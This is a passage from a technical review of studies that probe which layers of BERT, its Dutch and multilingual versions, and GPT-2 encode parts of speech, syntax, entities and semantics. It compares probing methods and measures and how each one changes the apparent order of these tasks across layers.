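de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, applied edge probing to BERTje, a Dutch BERT model, and to multilingual BERT. They found roughly the same order of tasks as in English. The mixing weights mostly peaked between layers 5 and 9 of 12, and always earlier in the multilingual model than in the Dutch one. They suggest that multilingual BERT has to begin turning its representations back into specific words sooner because it has so many languages and such a large vocabulary.

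de Vries and colleagues also trained a probe on each layer separately. At some layers, this probe did worse than at the layer before, while adding the same layer to a mixing probe improved its score. Such a layer contributes something new but makes other information harder to extract. A single-layer curve falls there and a cumulative curve rises, so the two kinds of probe disagree even about the direction of the change.

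*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) searches for a smaller network inside BERT that performs the task. BERT's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a switch on each weight and a classifier on top. A penalty pushes the switches towards zero, and a switch at zero removes its weight. Cao and colleagues then count how many weights remain in each layer.

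Removing the BERT weights that a classifier can do without shows which layers' computation it needs. It doesn't show where the answer first becomes readable, because the classifier always reads BERT's final output. The layers where the surviving weights are found still follow a version of the traditional order, from parts of speech through dependencies to named entities. In a copy of BERT with trained embeddings but random weights in its layers, the surviving weights are spread evenly across the layers, so the order in the trained model is unlikely to come from the search procedure alone.

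Cao et al. and de Vries et al. both report agreement with Tenney et al., but they disagree about where named entities fall in the order. Cao et al. put dependencies before entities, while de Vries et al. describe the order as parts of speech, entities, dependencies and coreference. The position of named entities in BERT-large also depended on the choice of measure.

Li and colleagues found larger disagreements in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. For the MLP probe, they used the mixing weights. For prompting, whose dispute with control tasks came up earlier, they removed 48 of the model's 144 attention heads (the separate units of its attention parts) and counted the survivors in each layer. They also searched for surviving heads with a linear probe. The centres of gravity gave these orders:

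| Method | What it counts | Order, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| MLP probe | Mixing weights | Parts of speech, constituents, semantic roles, entities, coreference |
| Linear probe | Surviving heads | Constituents, semantic roles and coreference all below parts of speech; entities above |
| Prompting | Surviving heads | Semantic roles, coreference, constituents, entities, parts of speech |

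Parts of speech come first with the MLP probe and last with prompting. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't base claims about order on a single method.

Mixing weights and surviving heads are different quantities, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the probe. The head counts also limit the centres of gravity to a narrow range. Each layer has 12 heads, so the 96 surviving heads must occupy at least eight layers, which keeps their centre of gravity between 4.5 and 8.5. Removing heads also reduced prompting's accuracy on semantic roles from 85% to 70%, so the surviving heads don't include everything the full model uses for the task. These results are good evidence that the order depends on the method, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 processes semantic roles before parts of speech.

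### The sentences in the test set

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, kept the probe and the expected-layer measure fixed and varied the test examples, focusing on context length, the distance between the first and last tokens of the spans. For coreference, dependencies, semantic roles and relations, the expected layer rises as the test set includes examples with longer contexts.

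The mix of example lengths in a test set can reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose dependencies have an expected layer of 3 for short examples and 6 for long ones, while entities have 4 and 7. Dependencies come first at either length. But if the test set contains only long dependencies and short entities, entities come first, at 4 against 6. Slobodkin and colleagues found this pattern in BERT-base. Dependencies had the lower expected layer in every range of lengths, but the order reversed when entities of length 3 to 5 were compared with dependencies of length 9 or more.

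Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the original measurements but dispute the interpretation, since a task may have a later expected layer only because its examples span more words. By choosing the mix of context lengths for each of seven tasks, they could order the tasks by expected layer in 196 different ways. That is a lot for a supposedly fixed pipeline, though context length alone can't produce most of the 5,040 possible orders. They recommend plotting the expected layer separately for each range of lengths, or giving two tasks the same mix of lengths before comparing them.

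### Testing the pipeline statistically

According to *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022), Tenney and colleagues judged the order of the tasks by looking at their plots. Niu and colleagues instead calculated how strongly each summary measure correlates with the traditional order of all eight tasks. The correlation is very strong for the expected layer (r = 0.933), but for the centre of gravity it is weak (r = 0.319) and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

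The correlation is weak partly because of which tasks are tested. Both measures support the same order for five tasks, but Niu and colleagues also include entities and the two semantic tasks with nearly uniform mixing weights. Uniform weights always have their centre of gravity at layer 12, so the semantic tasks can't rank as the deepest if other tasks have weights concentrated in higher layers.

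They also object to averaging layer numbers at all. Layers have an order, but the step from layer 2 to layer 3 may not be equivalent to the step from layer 20 to layer 21. The median, the layer by which half the total gain has arrived, doesn't require equal steps. In the earlier example, with gains of 8 points at layer 1 and 2 points at layer 11, the median is layer 1 and the expected layer is 3.

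Niu and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only the ranks of each task's gains. With this correction, the result still correlates strongly with the traditional order (r = −0.793; the negative sign means that the gains of more semantic tasks are less concentrated in early layers). But the evenness of a task's gains across layers correlates with the order even more strongly (r = −0.869). They conclude that the data fit another explanation equally well, in which BERT processes all kinds of information in parallel throughout its layers and semantic information is just spread more evenly.

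Tenney and colleagues' gains are consistent with that reading. Niu and colleagues point out that the largest gain comes in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in layer 1 for six of them. In a strict pipeline, the largest gain for coreference would come in a much later layer than the largest gain for parts of speech.

Niu and colleagues also tested ten sentence-classification tasks that Jawahar and colleagues had used in 2019 to argue for a similar order in BERT, with surface features first, then syntax, then semantics. Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc, which learns separate weights for tokens and layers in each sentence, and trained it with 20 random seeds. They measured agreement with the proposed order by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. It was 0.50 for all the tasks but only 0.13 without the surface tasks, such as predicting a sentence's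 length. On this evidence, surface tasks come first, but syntax and semantics are hard to tell apart by layer.

The labels may be part of the difficulty. The "semantic" tasks include verb tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, which Niu and colleagues agree are arguably matters of grammar. If they are, a probe should find them in much the same layers as syntax.

### Order, layer and sharpness

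| Study | What it changed | Order of tasks | Location | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenney and colleagues | Mixing weights or score gains | Same for five tasks; entities move | Layers 9–20 or 1–7 of 24 | Syntax more concentrated than semantics |
| Fayyaz and colleagues | Compression at each layer; two more models | Not the focus | Earlier in XLNet, deeper in ELECTRA | Not the focus |
| Kunz and Kuhlmann | Comparison with layer 0 or the previous layer | Reverses for parts of speech; weak for syntax | Syntax moves from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 2 | Most of the gain in the first three layers |
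| de Vries and colleagues | Dutch and multilingual models | Roughly the same | Earlier in the multilingual model | Gradual, and different for each kind of word |
| Cao and colleagues | Surviving weights | Same for three tasks | Not the focus | Concentrated only in the trained model |
| Li and colleagues | Prompting, MLP or linear probe on GPT-2 | Three different orders | Parts of speech move from lowest to highest | Not the focus |
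| Slobodkin and colleagues | Length of the test examples | 196 possible orders | Later for longer examples in four tasks | Not the focus |
| Niu and colleagues | Statistical tests; a new probe | Strong by expected layer, weak by centre of gravity | Varies with the random seed | Varies between sentences |

The order of tasks holds up best, though in a weaker form than originally claimed. Parts of speech come before coreference in both BERT models that Tenney and colleagues probed, in the Dutch replication, and in GPT-2 with the MLP probe. All of these studies use some version of the edge probe, though, and prompting gives the opposite result. The order of the tasks in between, especially entities and dependencies, changes too easily to support a claim about how the model works.

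The exact layer in a claim such as "BERT resolves syntax at layer 6" is not robust, so the claim must specify at least the model, the probe and the summary measure to have a definite meaning. Even relative depth is only partly stable across models. Tenney and colleagues found each task at about the same fraction of the way through the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, but Fayyaz and colleagues found different depths in three models with the same number of layers. Li and Subramani cite work that places the shift from surface features to abstract ones earlier in newer models such as Llama and OLMo.

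Sharpness is the hardest of the three to judge, because most of these measures average over a whole test set. If BERT settled each sentence abruptly, but at different layers, the average curve would still rise gradually. GridLoc's layer weights vary between sentences. In a task of detecting whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, the layer with the highest weight had a standard deviation across sentences of 2.2 layers with one random seed and 0.8 with another. Some of the apparent spread therefore comes from training the probe.

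Averages over a task, such as a single curve for part-of-speech tagging, also combine kinds of word that follow different patterns across layers. When de Vries and colleagues separated the part-of-speech tags, scores for closed classes such as pronouns and determiners rose for about six layers and then stayed level. Scores for verbs kept improving for longer than those for nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers.

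Individual sentences can reverse the average order, in which entity type comes before semantic role. A poster by Tenney and colleagues follows the phrase "he smoked toronto in the playoffs" through the 12 layers of BERT-base. By layer 2 or 3, the probe identifies the semantic role of "toronto" as the one being beaten. It changes the entity label from a place to an organisation, the sports team, only over layers 3 to 7.
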